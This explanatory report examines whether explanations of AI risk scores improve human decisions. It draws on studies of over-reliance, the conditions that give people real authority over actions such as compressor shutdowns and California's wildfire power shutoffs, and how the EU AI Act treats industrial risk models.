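In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024), who also led the chocolate experiments, reviewed the conflicting evidence from 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without the maps, 55% found that the maps helped in at least one condition or measure, 30% found that they hurt and 70% found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because a single study could find all three.

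Maps were most consistently useful to people who were checking the AI itself for bugs and biases, and much less useful to people who had to classify the image. Even for checking the AI, maps in one study did not always reveal whether it was relying on the picture or its caption. These results suggest that an engineer who reviews a risk model before it goes into service may gain more from its explanations than an operator who uses it every day. Con Edison's team benefited in this way when they found that neutral cables only seemed to predict manhole fires.

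Much of the rest probably depends on whether people can check the explanation for themselves. Müller cites an earlier review in which Fok and Weld (2023) suggest that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A heatmap on a circuit board does this very well, because the worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. The chocolate boxes also did this for false alarms, which people dismissed a second faster without making more errors. But when laypeople had to tell similar bird species or dog breeds apart, a highlight on the beak was little help to someone who didn't know what the beak should look like.

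People who act on a risk score can check some of its inputs, but not how the model weighs them. A planner can confirm from the records that maintenance is overdue, and a technician can check the vibration with a handheld meter. Neither can check whether vibration of 7 mm/s should multiply the odds by five. Explanations of risk scores are therefore likely to help people catch errors in the inputs more than errors in the model.

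Expertise has a less predictable effect. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the Siemens staff. Müller found that maps usually did not help medical experts classify images from their own field, and did not make sonar specialists more accurate when looking for mines. Experts already know where to look, and highlights can even hinder them. A 2008 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, cited by Müller and colleagues, found that computer-generated marks improved the performance of weaker readers and harmed that of stronger ones.

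Time pressure probably makes people rely more on explanations, though the evidence is limited. The chocolate inspectors had five seconds, and when a box marked an intact bar, they spent less time searching the rest of the mould. The control-room participants turned to the AI when they were short of time. Neither experiment varied the deadline, so the size of the effect is unknown.

If an explanation mainly makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers, it improves decisions when the AI is accurate and worsens them when it is not. For the radiologists, the heatmap raised the share of right answers they followed by 9.7 points and lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 6.9 points. If those rates held for other models, the heatmap would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. This threshold treats all errors as equally serious. If accepting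 a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold would rise to about 88%.

Müller and colleagues note that when visual cues are usually right, people are less likely to notice when one is wrong. Improving a model can therefore reduce the number of errors while making people less likely to catch those that remain.

### Trust is not accuracy

Vendors and researchers often ask people whether they trust a system or find its explanations helpful. The answers are useful to designers, because a display can't help people who refuse to open it, but they are poor evidence of whether explanations improve decisions. Müller reports that saliency maps often increased people's trust in an AI without improving their performance with it.

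Explanations can affect trust and accuracy differently. In experiments by Ma and colleagues (2024) that Haag includes, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness, but whether they improved accuracy depended on the method. In a study by Leichtmann and colleagues (2023), visitors to an art festival used an app to judge mushrooms. Highlighted pictures improved their decisions but had no effect on their trust.

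Increasing people's trust in the AI improves decisions only if they trusted it too little before. This was the case at Siemens, where workers who saw only the score overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct answers. At a plant where planners already accept nearly every alert, a display that increases trust further would make decisions worse.

Explanations do not reliably reduce workload. The control-room students found the work easier with the AI panel, which is valuable in an emergency, but work can also feel easier because people have stopped checking. Müller lists several studies in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them.

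Some decisions have no right answer, which makes accuracy hard to measure. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll give the example of judging whether a flawed piece of food still looks edible. An explanation could shift a person's standard for such a judgement without making it better or worse. Whether a 10% risk is acceptable on a particular pump is partly a judgement of this kind.

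### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to show the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) tested this on people trying to spot fake hotel reviews, in an experiment that Haag summarises. Some saw only the words that supported the AI's answer, and others also saw the words that counted against it. The second group relied less on wrong answers but was not significantly more accurate overall, most likely because it also rejected more right answers. That may still be worthwhile when the action is consequential, because shutting down a plant over a wrong score is far worse than making a second phone call about a right one.

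Showing people the AI's confidence has had a similar result. When Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess incomes, confidence scores helped them trust the AI more when that trust was warranted. Neither the confidence scores nor a list of SHAP factors made their decisions more accurate. A calibrated risk score already contains this confidence information, since 23% and 90% indicate different degrees of confidence, but replacing the number with a red light would remove it.

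Information about the AI's reliability may help more. In a study by Maehigashi and colleagues (2024), people looked for rotten strawberries among fresh ones. On the harder pictures, heatmaps worked better when the researchers also told people how reliable the AI was and what it was meant to do. The Siemens workers knew that their AI could make mistakes but not how often. A planner could learn both from a line such as "9 of 40 similar compressors broke down".

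People could also record their own decision before they see the score. A planner who has studied the vibration trend and the maintenance log before seeing the 23% can form a judgement that doesn't simply copy the model's mistakes. The factory and chocolate experiments don't test this, because participants saw the AI's output before or alongside the picture. But the chocolate results suggest why it might work, and that it would slow decisions down. People who had no box to look at searched more of the mould, but they took 3.2 seconds to judge a faulty one, compared with 1.2 seconds with a correct box.

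Deciding first would give up most of that saving, and people might then stick to their first answer, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance. Deciding first seems reasonable for a decision to shut down a plant or keep running a doubtful compressor, but it would not work for a planner with 65 alerts, who would soon start typing "inspect" before reading anything.

Explanations can also help in training. Müller found that highlights consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart when used as feedback, and that the benefit lasted into a later test. A firm could use old cases in the same way, asking new planners to judge a machine's records before showing them the score, the factors and what the technician found. This builds knowledge that planners can use to challenge a score, including one whose explanation is wrong.

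Before installing any of these remedies, a firm can test them on its own staff. It could take 100 past cases in which inspections had established the machine's condition, and simulate a fault such as a loose sensor in the data for 20 of them, so that the score is wrong. Each planner would judge half of the cases with the score alone and half with the score and its explanation, with the halves swapped between planners. The firm should then count separately how often planners follow right scores and how often they reject wrong ones. If the explanation raises the first figure and lowers the second, it has made planners defer more to the score, and the firm should not rely on them to catch errors caused by faults such as loose sensors.

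## What human authority over an action requires

Human authority over an action is the real power to take, refuse, delay or reverse it. A planner may spot the loose sensor behind a bad score and still lack this authority because she cannot change what happens to the machine. A simple test is to ask whether the action would have changed if the person had reached a different conclusion on good grounds. If the plant would have stopped the compressor on Monday whatever the planner thought, she had no authority over the stop.

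Authority of this kind depends on six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for the planner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She knows the score, what lies behind it and what the model leaves out | The screen omits the new seal |
| Competence | She can judge whether the readings make sense | She has never assessed a machine without a score |
| Time | She can read, think and act before it is too late | She has 65 alerts and half an hour |
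| Permission | The firm's rules let her take or refuse the action | She can order an inspection but not a shutdown |
| A workable alternative | The plant can live with a different choice | There is no crew and no spare compressor |
| No penalty for reasonable dissent | She won't suffer for disagreeing on good grounds, even if she turns out to be wrong | Her manager counts her overrides |

All six requirements can be met to varying degrees, but a serious failure in one can make the others useless. A planner who understands the compressor perfectly but has no crew to send is hardly better able to act than one who doesn't understand it at all.

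An explanation of the score gives the person acting on it information and, with practice, some competence. But it takes time to use, and it doesn't change what they are permitted to do, what alternatives they have or what penalties they face. A firm could therefore improve its explanations for years without giving anyone more authority.

### Approval steps and legal responsibility

A person can approve an action without having real authority over it, though firms often treat an approval step as proof that someone is in charge. A planner with 65 alerts to review in half an hour has less than 28 seconds for each, which leaves little time to do more than click "approve". A technician who presses an emergency stop button has real authority over the machine, even without a formal approval step.

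Legal responsibility for an action is different from control over it. A site manager may have to answer in court for a shutdown that happened while he was asleep. A contractor who refuses to enter a tank controls that job but isn't legally responsible for the plant. Some laws require human oversight of automated systems, but a law can't by itself give the overseer the equipment or time needed to act, such as a spare compressor or another ten minutes.

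### A gas release that leaves 90 seconds

Suppose gas escapes from a pipe joint and will reach a lit furnace in 90 seconds. The detector takes 15 seconds to respond and the isolation valve takes 40 seconds to close, which leaves the operator 35 seconds. Noticing the alarm takes 10 seconds, checking a second detector takes 10 and pressing the button takes 5, leaving 10 seconds to think. Even an explanation as short as the compressor's takes 15 seconds to read, so if the operator read one, the gas would reach the furnace before the valve closed.

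The operator is allowed to close the valve but has too little time to exercise much authority over it. The engineers who decide, months earlier, whether the valve should close automatically have that authority. They have time to study what sets off the detectors and how often the alarms are false, so a detailed explanation is useful to them, as it is to operators in a drill.

If a needless closure would be expensive but harmless, the valve should close automatically. An "approve" button would put the operator's name on the decision and use up some of the 35 seconds. If closing the valve could itself cause an accident, for example by raising the pressure upstream, the engineers need to address that risk in the design, because nobody will work it out in 10 seconds.

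### A supervisor who must justify overrides

A shift supervisor has to write a paragraph about every alert he overrides, but he can accept one with a single click. If he doubts 20 of his 65 alerts and each paragraph takes ten minutes, overriding those 20 will take him more than three hours. He'll probably accept most of them instead. The requirement discourages dissent, though the firm may not have intended that.

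An explanation that lists only the reasons for an alert makes the alert harder to override, because the supervisor has to work out the case against it himself. The firm can make the effort equal by asking for a one-line reason whether he accepts the alert or overrides it.

People will soon copy that line from the screen. A better question is what they checked that the screen didn't show, such as a reading from a handheld meter or a call to the technician. Even at 30 seconds each, answering for 65 alerts would take about half an hour, so the firm should probably ask only about consequential actions and a random sample of the others.

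### A low score and a smell of gas

Suppose a model estimates a 0.4% chance of a gas leak at a valve station during this shift, and a worker there reports smelling gas. If workers report a smell in 90% of shifts with a leak and in 1% of shifts without one, the report multiplies the odds of a leak by 90 and raises the probability to about 27%. The score may have been perfectly calibrated, but the model has no input for what people smell.

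An explanation is useful here mainly for what it leaves out. If the factors are pressure, valve age and the date of the last inspection, the control room can see that the smell is new evidence. Someone in a hurry could easily make the opposite mistake and read a list of reassuring factors as an answer to the worker. (The absence of a smell proves much less. Noses tire, and hydrogen sulphide deadens the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations.)

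A low risk score raises no alert, so the worker has nothing to override. She needs permission to start an action as well as to refuse one. Many industrial firms provide this through stop-work authority, the right of any worker, including a contractor, to halt a job that looks dangerous. The worker doesn't have to prove the danger first, and the firm promises not to punish her if the job turns out to be safe.

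It is easier to promise workers that they can stop a job without penalty than to keep that promise. A contractor on a fixed price loses money for every hour the job is stopped, so the firm should pay for that time. Managers should also not ask her why she stopped work when the risk score was only 0.4%. If a large site records no stoppages in a year, its managers should worry, because it is more likely that people are afraid to stop than that nothing ever looked dangerous.

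### A trip that nobody may veto

The compressor's operator has instructions to stop it if vibration reaches 9 mm/s. Suppose a separate device, called a safety trip, stops it automatically at 11 mm/s, and nobody can veto the stop. By the definition above, the operator has no authority over that stop. This is sensible because at 11 mm/s the machine may be seconds from breaking up, and an operator under pressure to keep production going might risk leaving it running.

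People still have authority over the trip at other times. Engineers choose the 11 mm/s limit, a manager has to approve any temporary bypass, and someone decides when to restart. The rule can be explained in a sentence, but the person deciding when to restart needs much more information, including which sensor reached the limit and whether a second sensor gave a similar reading.

A framework from Norway's offshore industry helps to separate trips from scores. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, start from safety barriers, the measures that prevent a dangerous event or limit its consequences. A barrier may include technical elements, such as a trip, and operational ones, meaning safety-critical tasks that people carry out. The authors work for the energy company Equinor, not the regulator. They give AI three possible roles:

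- **It can be a technical barrier element**, for example by shutting down equipment.
- **It can support technical barrier elements**, for example by detecting that a shutdown valve has become slow to close.
- **It can support people's safety-critical tasks**, for example by helping operators to diagnose a fault during an alarm flood.

A risk score that helps an operator decide whether to stop the compressor supports a person's task, so the six conditions matter. If the firm connects the score directly to the stop valve, the model becomes part of a technical barrier. Such barriers should, as far as practicable, be independent of other systems and keep working when those systems fail.

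The trip should have its own sensor, so that one dead sensor can't disable both the trip and the score. Suppose the score misses 20% of dangerous faults and the trip fails 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, about 0.2% of dangerous faults get past both. But if the trip's failures all come from a dead vibration sensor that the score also relies on, 1% get past both, five times as many.

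Ringstad and colleagues also criticise approaches to AI risk that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that they can do the job. Their framework sorts the problem, and they accept that it still needs practical tools. A firm that uses it must at least state what it expects the person to do, rather than only that "a human is in the loop".

### Stopping and continuing

Authority to stop a process should usually be easier to obtain than authority to continue it. Suppose two people independently watch a process, and each recognises 80% of dangerous situations and wrongly sees danger in 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 situations, 20 of them dangerous, the number of missed dangers and unnecessary stops depends on whether either person can stop the process alone or both must agree.

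| | Dangers missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Either person can stop the process | 0.8 | 96 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 7.2 | 2 |

Letting either person stop the process prevents about six more accidents and causes about 93 more needless stops. That is worthwhile if an accident costs more than about 15 times as much as a needless stop, and a fire or explosion usually costs far more than that. Restarting should then require agreement from both people, or from someone who has examined the danger.

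The calculation assumes the two people's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if both read the same list of factors on the same screen. It would be better for one of them to look at the machine.

The case for making it easy to stop also depends on stopping being safe. Halting a pump that cools a reactor is not safe, and neither is cutting off a town's electricity. In these cases, stopping and continuing can both do harm, and somebody has to compare the two.

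### Turning off the power to prevent wildfires

California's electricity companies have to make this comparison. In high winds, a branch can hit a power line, or a line can break, and start a fire that spreads too fast to put out. The companies sometimes turn the power off beforehand, which they call a public safety power shutoff. Their permission to do this comes from a 2012 ruling by the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to the CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*. After each shutoff, the company has to publish a report on its reasons.

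On 15 July 2026, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut the power to 5,186 customers in eight counties. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes the models behind the decision. One model estimates the probability that the weather will cause a fault that interrupts the supply (an outage), and a second estimates the probability that such a fault will start a fire. PG&E multiplies them:

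P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage).

The outage model draws on about 650,000 past outages and includes wind, the age of the poles and the trees that could fall on the line. PG&E then combines the chance of ignition with the chance that a fire would become catastrophic. It also uses simulations of how a fire would spread, which let it shut off a line where a fire would be bad enough, even if the line is unlikely to fail.

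Southern California Edison, which serves much of the south of the state, relies more directly on wind speed. It combines wind, dry air and dry vegetation into a fire index from 1 to 17, then applies a separate wind limit to each circuit. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026) describes the method. The table compares the two companies' rules for local distribution lines.

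| | PG&E | Southern California Edison |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An Officer-in-Charge, briefed by a meteorologist | An Incident Commander |
| Minimum fire conditions | Include sustained wind above 19 mph and humidity below 30% | Fire index usually at 13 |
| Further limits | A combined fire score above 6, or simulated fires that exceed limits on speed (0.375 mph) and flame length (10 feet) | For bare wires, usually 31 mph sustained and 46 mph in gusts; for covered wires, 40 and 58 mph |
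| Customers cut off in the July 2026 event | 5,186 | 65 |
| Damage or hazards found afterwards | None | None |

Neither company treats its limits as fully automatic. PG&E has no single threshold that requires a shutoff, and Edison lowers its wind limits when, for example, a circuit is in poor condition or firefighters are scarce. Edison bases most of its decisions on live wind readings, but if the forecast is bad enough, it can act before the wind reaches the usual limit on some circuits where a fire could spread through a town or the equipment may be weak.

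### What the officer weighs

Both companies also divide the harm from a possible wildfire by the harm from the shutoff for each circuit. A ratio above one favours the shutoff. PG&E counts deaths and the cost of burned buildings as wildfire harm. For the shutoff, it estimates deaths from the loss of power, the time customers spend without it and the money they lose, with extra weight for especially vulnerable customers. Of those who lost power in July, 151 were in a programme for people with medical needs.

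The ratio depends on several judgements about value. Southern California Edison gives safety half the total weight, and reliability and money a quarter each. It assumes a shutoff lasts 24 hours and costs each customer $250. An officer who sees only the final ratio can't tell how much it depends on these figures.

A larger problem is what the ratio may leave out. A shutoff is certain to do some harm, but a line left on will probably not start a fire. If p is the probability that it will, W the harm from the fire and S the harm from the shutoff, then turning off the power is worthwhile when

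p × W > S, or equivalently W/S > 1/p.

If a fire would do 200 times as much harm as the shutoff, the shutoff makes sense only if the chance of a fire is above 0.5%. PG&E's listed inputs for its ratio include the simulated consequences of a fire, but not the chance that the line would start one. If the list is complete, a ratio above one means only that a fire would do more harm than the shutoff. PG&E considers the chance of ignition when it chooses which circuits to examine, but it can also choose a circuit based on the fire simulations alone.

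In July, the ratio was above one for all 24 distribution circuits that PG&E was considering shutting off. PG&E notes that its eight-hour fire simulations can badly understate the danger, so its meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one. That is a reasonable use of human judgement, but it means that the ratio does little to restrain the company.

The Officer-in-Charge had most of what authority requires. The meteorologists had identified the danger on 13 July, and the officer decided at 12:30 on 15 July, so there was time to study the forecasts. The officer also had access to outside opinions. One National Weather Service office issued a fire warning for part of the area, while two others discussed the danger but decided against one.

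PG&E spared about 22,784 customers through measures that reduced the effect of the shutoff. For the rest, it considered and rejected the alternatives of cutting back more vegetation and stopping lines from switching themselves back on after a fault. It concluded that these measures alone would not reduce the risk enough, but gave no numbers in that explanation.

Patrols inspected the lines afterwards and found no damage or hazards, such as branches caught in the wires, although gusts had reached 55 mph. This is some evidence that the lines would not have started a fire, just as finding an undamaged bearing during a compressor repair suggests that the compressor would have kept running. The evidence is not conclusive, because a branch can brush a live wire, cause a spark and blow away.

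### What the regulator criticised

CPUC (2021) found that PG&E, Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had each failed to follow its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs. The companies must now quantify the harm a shutoff does and explain how they weighed it against the benefit.

Edison didn't always do so. In January 2025, during exceptional winds, it turned off the power to 515,589 customers in two events. Southern California Edison (2025) attributed the decision in the larger event to "a thorough assessment of multiple factors". The regulator fined the company $7.87 million that December. CPUC's *Citation Issued Pursuant to Resolution WSEB-1* (2025) lists 29 categories of violation, including 184,960 failures to warn customers beforehand. It also lists five circuits that Edison shut off, giving "N/A" instead of a ratio and not explaining why the benefits outweighed the harm.

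A ratio can be missing for a good reason. One of PG&E's transmission lines also had no wildfire data in July 2026, but PG&E explained that the line had no customers and would lose power only because of its connection to another line. Edison's Incident Commander may have had equally good reasons for the five circuits, but without a record of them, nobody outside the company can tell a sound judgement from an oversight.

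Alice Reynolds, then the regulator's president, had already complained about the programme as a whole. In *SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (CPUC, 2025), a letter to Edison's chief executive, she insisted that shutoffs be a last resort and criticised their scope and duration, recent changes to the criteria, and the notifications. Edison had started 20 shutoff events in 2024, and the state's other electric utilities had started 14 combined.

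### The people who set the thresholds

Changes to the criteria may matter more than any one commander's decision. Southern California Edison (2025) expected its new way of applying the fire index to produce 20% to 40% more days on alert, and events up to twice as large, in weather like that of 2024. An Incident Commander can still keep a circuit on, but has to do so by overriding a limit that someone else has lowered.

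It is hard to tell how much difference the new criteria have made. LAist (2025) reported that nearly 526,000 Edison customers had lost power in shutoffs by 1 August 2025, up from about 137,000 in all of 2024. But the January windstorms account for nearly all of the 2025 total.

The best alternatives to a shutoff also have to be in place long before the wind rises, because an Incident Commander can't replace bare wires with covered ones on the day. Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) examined 22 circuits that had repeated shutoffs in 2025. For half of them, it estimated that the higher wind limits allowed by completed line work would cut the time above the limits by about 90% or more. The managers who decide which wires to cover first therefore help determine how often a commander has to choose between cutting power and risking a fire.

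The Eaton fire, which devastated much of Altadena on 7 January 2025, exposed another weakness of thresholds. Edison left its transmission lines in the area on. Its chief executive said the company would normally consider a shutoff only in winds of 60 to 80 mph, and that its readings were lower (Los Angeles Times, *Altadena winds weren't strong enough to warrant Edison shutting off transmission lines*, 2025). A nearby weather station recorded gusts of 63 mph earlier that day, 59 mph shortly before the fire, and 70 mph later.

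CBS News' *California's Eaton Fire in Altadena sparked by SoCal Edison electric tower* reports that an 18-month Los Angeles County investigation attributed the fire to electrical arcing on a tower that was out of service. The debate had at first centred on whether the live lines should have stayed on. Shutting them off might still have helped, since live lines can induce a current in an idle line beside them. But people deciding which live lines to turn off can easily overlook a line that everyone believes is dead. Even a faithful explanation of why the wind was below the limit would not have shown the commander that the idle tower needed checking.

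Turning off a transmission line also requires knowing whether the rest of the grid can operate without it. PG&E checks this with the state's grid operator, which can take several hours. Earlier studies of the grid without certain lines drew attention after the Eaton fire, but Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted Edison and the grid operator as saying that these were for long-term planning and played no part in shutoff decisions. If nobody has completed the operational check in time, the commander may have permission to turn off the line but no workable way to do it.

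Commanders also face the same uneven penalties as planners who reject alerts. A fire can reveal that they were wrong to leave a line on, but almost nothing can show that a shutoff was needless. Edison faced numerous lawsuits within days of the Eaton fire. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to turn off the power when in doubt, and fines for unexplained shutoffs help offset that incentive.

### Losing the skill to take over

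Even when all six conditions hold at first, competence can fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the routine work through which operators learn a process, yet they must still take over when something unusual happens. They get less practice as the automation improves. She added that if a computer makes a decision using more information than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

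AI has revived this worry. In *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026), columnist Shawn Galloway warns that firms may get better at preventing accidents but worse at recovering when prevention fails. He offers more argument than evidence, but Ringstad and colleagues also list the loss of operators' skills among the risks of using AI around safety barriers.

Practice without the score could help staff keep their skills. Planners could assess a few machines each week before the score appears, and operators could run a stable process by hand for part of a shift, which is close to what Bainbridge suggested. Crews need a simulator to practice for rare emergencies. If a control room has five crews and a serious gas release happens once in ten years, each crew can expect to face one about every 50 years.

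This preserves the skill of judging a machine, but it does not fully answer her point about following the computer. A planner can check an additive model's arithmetic, but with an opaque model she may be able to judge only whether 23% seems about right. That is another reason to prefer an interpretable model for consequential actions wherever one is accurate enough.

### Taking the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

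Explanations can make this worse. Suppose a planner accepts a false alert and the firm shuts down a healthy compressor. If her screen showed that the vibration sensor was last checked in May, the firm can say it told her, and may not mention that she had 28 seconds to read the screen. A display that lists every possible weakness in the data protects the firm far more than the planner.

To judge the person fairly, investigators should therefore first check which of the six conditions held during that shift. If she lacked time or a workable alternative, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever arranged the work. The California fine is a reasonable model, since the regulator penalised Edison rather than the Incident Commander. Such a fine can't stop a company from blaming its own staff in private, but it gives senior managers a reason to fix the system.

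### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green's objection to human oversight policies is the hardest to answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

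He wrote about government, but a firm could make the same mistake by accepting a high rate of wrong risk scores on the grounds that planners review every alert. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that planners may miss many of the errors.

Stop-work authority and equal justification make it easier for people to object, but neither ensures that they will notice what is wrong. Green's demand for evidence addresses that problem better. Before a firm counts human review as a safeguard, it should run the trial with simulated sensor faults described earlier, but with the planners' normal workload and power to act. If planners catch 30% of the simulated faults, the firm should assume in its risk assessment that they will miss 70% of real ones.

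A model can still be worth using even if planners rarely correct it, because its scores may direct crews to worn bearings sooner than a fixed schedule would. But the firm can't rely on the planner to make up for the model's mistakes. Where a mistake could kill someone, the firm needs protection that depends on neither the model nor the planner, such as a trip with its own sensor or a relief valve that opens under pressure.

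## What regulators and safety agencies require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require some firms to log their industrial risk scores, tell users how to interpret them and give someone the power to overrule them. These duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" because of their purpose, however high or low their scores. The Act could therefore class a system that predicts a 0.4% chance of a gas leak as high-risk, yet barely regulate the one that produced the compressor's 23% score. It does not cover the compressor's automatic trip at 11 mm/s, because the trip is a fixed rule that engineers wrote and the Act applies only to AI.

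### Safety components

When an industrial risk score is classed as high-risk, it is usually because it is a "safety component" of critical infrastructure or of a regulated product. Critical infrastructure here means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A regulated product is one that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, and it counts only if that law requires an outside body to assess it.

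A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. If two vendors sold the same compressor model, one "to prevent gas releases" and the other "to cut downtime", only the first would have declared a safety purpose. The second vendor's model could still qualify if a missed fault would put people in danger. The danger must be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss does not count.

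The draft covers infrastructure operators only if a government has also designated them as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out. Two identical compressors can therefore have different legal status if they have different owners. An operator does not have to tell its software vendor about the designation and can instead ask for a compliant system in the purchase documents.

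### Stopping the compressor or scheduling an inspection

Suppose the firm uses a high compressor score either to close the valves and stop the machine, or only to add an inspection to the planner's queue.

| Where the compressor is | The score stops it | The score schedules inspections |
|---|---|---|
| On the gas network of a designated critical entity | High-risk | Probably not high-risk while the trip works independently |
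| On the gas network of any other operator | Not high-risk as infrastructure | Not high-risk as infrastructure |
| In a regulated product that needs outside assessment | High-risk | High-risk if the vendor sells it to prevent harm, or if a missed fault would endanger people |

The top right entry follows an example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list of cases. In that example, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is outside the high-risk category because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work without it. That reasoning would no longer apply if the firm relied on the score enough to remove the trip or inspect the compressor less often. The firm should reconsider the classification whenever it removes another safeguard.

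The product rules are stricter on maintenance scores. The Commission's draft lists detecting worn parts as a possible safety function if their failure could hurt someone, and a bearing in a compressor full of flammable gas could easily meet that test. The rules still apply if the score is sold as an add-on or a remote service.

According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change the purpose of an infrastructure system, so requiring a person to press "approve" before the stop valve operates would not change the system's classification under the Act. The Act does exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the human role can help to show that a task is of this kind. But a system that directly protects a gas network does more than prepare someone else's work.

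The Commission's own examples do not follow this principle consistently. The Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdowns. It does not treat a system as high-risk if it warns the control room of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads. It also excludes a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check, because that system merely enriches the operator's decision. It is hard to see a firm difference between these systems.

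The argument for exempting the outage warning is also incomplete. The Commission notes that a false warning would not create an outage, but it does not discuss what happens when the system fails to warn of a real one. Operators who rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves, so a missed warning could leave them worse off than having no system. The Commission's draft on products does count false negatives as failures.

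The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, so the final version may resolve some of this. Until then, a grid operator with an anomaly detector can reasonably argue either side.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A firm that builds a high-risk model for its own compressors is both provider and deployer.

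| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically logs events throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
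| 26 | Deployer | Oversight by people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is short for industrial equipment. A firm that kept only the minimum could delete the log of the compressor's 2 November score in early May, and Con Edison's cable insulation could take years to fail. The logging duty also covers only events in the AI system, so it does not require the fuller decision record described earlier.

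Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Because of that qualifier, a provider could probably comply without showing a list of contributing factors for each score. If the provider does show one, the article does not spell out a test for whether the list is faithful. A vendor could give careful instructions for reading a list that attributes a score to the wrong temperature sensor.

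Article 14 goes further, requiring that the people in charge of oversight be able to spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Together with Article 26, it addresses information, competence and permission, three of the six conditions for human authority. Neither article mentions the other three, which are enough time, a workable alternative and protection from punishment for reasonable dissent. A regulator could read some of them into the requirement that oversight be effective, or into the deployer's duty to support its staff. But a firm could satisfy much of the wording while giving a well-trained planner only 28 seconds per alert.

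Article 14 is harder to apply to an automatic shutdown that nobody may veto, because it says people should be able to override a system and bring it to a safe halt. But the article requires these measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, which probably allows such a shutdown if engineers oversee it in advance.

A firm can also take on the provider's duties by accident. If it buys a score meant for scheduling maintenance and connects it to the stop valve of a critical gas network, it has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for that exclusion before they use a score for a new purpose.

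### No individual right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a firm or public body uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but excludes critical infrastructure and AI that is high-risk only as part of a product.

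Article 86 therefore lets people demand an explanation when their loan application fails because of a credit score. It gives no such right to people who lose power because of a grid operator's risk score, or to a technician injured by a compressor that the model scored at 2%. Other laws may help them, but this one relies almost entirely on the provider's instructions to the deployer to explain industrial scores.

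The exclusion is partly reasonable. A credit score rates a person, who can often correct a mistake in it. A compressor's risk score rates a machine, which has no interests of its own, and a shutdown may affect thousands of people. Writing to each of them would not help the operator decide. But the exclusion also removes a source of outside pressure on the firm. If nobody affected by a decision can ask for the reasons, the firm has less incentive to make sure it can explain them.

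Scores about workers, such as the fatigue score mentioned earlier, could fall under the Act's separate rules on monitoring employees, where the right to an explanation does apply.

### What changed in 2026

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

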